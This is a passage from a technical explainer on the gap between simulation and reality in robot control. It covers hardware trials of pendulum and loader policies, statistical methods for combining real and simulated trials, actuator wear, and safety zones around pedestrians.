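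Developers usually also choose the policy in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real system by up to twice the limit, or 66.2 in the example.

For physical machines, the lemma has a more basic weakness. Suppose the toy plant's gain is 1 in the simulator and 1.001 in reality, with no noise. From an error of 1, the controller u = −1.2x leads to exactly 0 in the simulator and −0.0012 in reality. The predictions do not overlap, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and even the tighter formula allows the returns to differ by 99 out of 100. But the actual cost changes by only about one part in a million. If the next state has bell-curve noise, keeping ε_T below 0.01 requires predicting the state's mean to within 1.25% of the noise's standard deviation. A limit on the distance between the real and predicted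 states is usually more useful.

### What happened on real machines

Xu and Tran tried their two balancing policies on the laboratory pendulum, with five runs each. The policy trained on the simplified model failed in three runs, after about 4, 5 and 30 seconds. In the other two, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy trained on the detailed model succeeded in all five runs, even when taps pushed the pendulum as far as about 14° from vertical.

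Five runs per policy is a small sample. If the two policies were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that all three failures came from the first. The constant shaking makes the difference more convincing.

The first policy also balanced the pendulum when Xu and Tran simulated it on the detailed model, although the cart strayed slightly beyond its 0.2-meter limit. There was little sign in this simulation of the trouble on hardware. Their test over a wide range of starting states was a better guide, because the first policy succeeded much less often in it than the other policy did.

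Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, had similar trouble swinging the pendulum up. Just before the first policy broke a wheel, its command jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. They later added moderate noise to the simulator and saw the same violent switching, so a noise test could have saved the wheel. They then put a filter on the commands to smooth them and trained more policies, with different parameters varied in training. Only one worked in the laboratory. The table compares it with two that failed:

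| Parameters varied in training | Mean return, undisturbed simulator | Mean return, highest disturbance | Simulated swing-ups at highest disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three motor parameters (worked on hardware) | −1,371 | −1,747 | 100 of 100 |
| Three motor parameters and hinge friction | −1,329 | −2,327 | 88 of 100 |
| All physical parameters | −1,331 | −2,353 | 88 of 100 |

All three policies swung the pendulum up every time in the undisturbed simulator. The policy that later worked on hardware had the lowest return there, but the best return at the highest disturbance level. One success does not show that stress tests generally predict performance on hardware, but the team would have chosen the wrong policy if it had relied on return in the undisturbed simulator.

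The successful system typically took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the real pendulum from hanging to stably upright. In simulation, the pendulum first came close to upright after about two seconds. The two times measure slightly different things, but a bound on the finishing time derived from this simulator would still have been far too optimistic.

Lorentz and colleagues had better results with the 5-tonne loader, which swung itself up onto two wheels in 34 of 37 attempts:

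| Arm angle | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28° | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| 31° | 12 of 12 | 78% |
| 34° | 11 of 14 | 53% |

The policy still worked when the arm angle was slightly below the training range of 29° to 31°. Lorentz and colleagues attribute the failures at 34° to the greater inertia with a raised arm, which makes the machine harder to slow down at the top of the swing.

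In simulation, the swing-up controller succeeded in 1,000 out of 1,000 runs, which would support a success rate of at least 99.7%. However, a simulated run counted as a success if the loader tipped far enough for a second controller to take over, while the real loader also had to stay balanced afterward. The two success rates can't be compared directly, and the 12 successes on the real loader at 31° are too few to confirm a rate of 99.7%.

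Some differences between simulation and reality were favorable. When the arm moved during balancing, the real loader swayed less than the simulated one. It also drove on two wheels over bumps 75 cm high, although training had included only flat ground.

### Measuring the gap

An engineer can measure the sim-to-real gap by starting the machine and the simulator from the same state, giving them the same command, and recording how far apart they end up. A simulation-gap function uses such measurements to bound the gap for each state and command. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network as this function, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) covers random behavior.

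A reachability proof can include this limit as another disturbance, like an actuator tolerance. Finding a limit that holds for a whole run is difficult. Suppose an engineer measures the gap in 59 randomly chosen steps and takes the largest value. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future steps will exceed it, but that could still be an average of five steps in a 100-step run. For a claim about complete runs, the engineer can record the largest gap in each of 59 runs and take the highest of those. This limit applies only to the tested policy, because another policy may take the machine into states where the simulator is less accurate.

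### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Engineers can also correct the simulator's average result without modeling its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulated copy of the same scene and run many more scenes in simulation only. One version of their estimate is

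mean simulated score in the extra scenes + mean of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra scenes. In 40 paired scenes, the simulated robot succeeds 32 times and the real one 28 times. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 70%.

How precise this is depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials:

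| Method | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 40 real trials alone | 7.2 points |
| Paired trials, where the real robot fails in 10% of scenes that the simulated one completes, and all other results agree | 4.9 points |
| Paired trials, with the same success rates but unrelated results | 9.7 points |

In the second row, the combined test is as precise as 87 real trials. In the third row, the simulator adds more noise than information, so the engineer would do better to ignore it. A simulator can therefore be useless for this purpose even if its average success rate is right.

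Badithela and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials and any simulator error, as long as the scores have known limits and the scenes for the real trials are randomly sampled. They tested two robot-arm policies with varied objects and starting positions, and got similar bounds with 20 to 25% fewer real trials. The reduction is useful but much smaller than in the example. They also describe a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. As a safeguard, one version of the method reserves a quarter of the error allowance for an interval calculated from the real trials alone.

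The two policies learned by imitating demonstrations, but the statistics do not depend on how a policy was trained. *A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for delicate handling tasks. It builds the simulated copies with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images as a cloud of soft colored blobs.

### Factors that the trials leave out

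Real trials correct only for differences that appear in them. Suppose Lorentz and colleagues had tested the loader only at 28° and 31°. All 23 of those runs succeeded, and an engineer who treated them as a random sample of normal use would claim a success rate of at least 87.8%. At 34°, the loader succeeded in only 79% of runs. Pairing the 23 runs with simulated ones would not have revealed this lower success rate.

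An engineer can allow for an omitted factor if someone can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. If operating records show that the arm is above 31° in at most 5% of swing-ups, the engineer can assume that the loader fails in all of those swing-ups. That adds at most 5 percentage points to the failure rate, so α is 0.05. This works only for factors that somebody has thought of, because no one keeps records on an unknown factor. If every trial takes place in the same mild weather, the results cannot show whether cold matters.

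### Wear

As an actuator wears, its gain can leave the range that a bound covers. The toy controller's cost is at most 1.061 for actuator gains between 0.8 and 1.2. If the gain starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 a month, it leaves this range after 20 months. No number of tests on a new machine can detect this, because the gain is still close to 1.

The operator therefore needs an upper limit on the rate of wear, from maintenance records or the manufacturer. Suppose the gain never falls by more than 0.01 a month. If technicians measure the gain every six months and replace any actuator with a gain below 0.86, the gain will never drop below 0.80, and the bound stays valid. If they measure it only once a year, they have to replace any actuator with a gain below 0.92.

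The wear rate can also depend on the policy. Xu and Tran point out that rapidly oscillating commands tend to increase wear, even when they are closer to the mathematical optimum. The old wear rate may therefore no longer apply after an operator installs a new policy.

### Surroundings that react

People may change their behavior in response to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it. Engineers use recorded paths to choose the zone's radius, so that the zone contains the real path with, say, 95% probability.

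If the recordings show that pedestrians stay close to the predicted path, the engineers can shrink the zone's radius and let the car drive faster. But pedestrians may behave differently around a faster car, and then the old recordings no longer support the new radius. New recordings might lead to another radius, another driving plan and another change in behavior.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by updating the plan in small steps. They assume a limit β on how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's commands (not the error probability from before). The radius for the new plan is then

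radius from the latest recordings + β × largest change in any command

For example, suppose the latest recordings give a radius of 1.2 meters, β is 0.5 meters for each meter per second squared, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 meters per second squared. The new radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 meters. The engineers then drive with the new plan, record new paths and repeat the calculation. The team proves that the plans and radii converge under further conditions. It demonstrates the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

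The engineers can't estimate β from the recordings, because these show only how pedestrians respond to plans the car has already used. They also need a first plan that is already safe, which usually means starting with a very large radius. The hardest assumption to defend is that small changes in how the car drives cause only small changes in how pedestrians walk. A pedestrian at the curb either waits or crosses, and a slightly slower car may be enough to change that decision. The pedestrian's path then shifts by the width of the road, which is too large a change for any useful value of β to cover.
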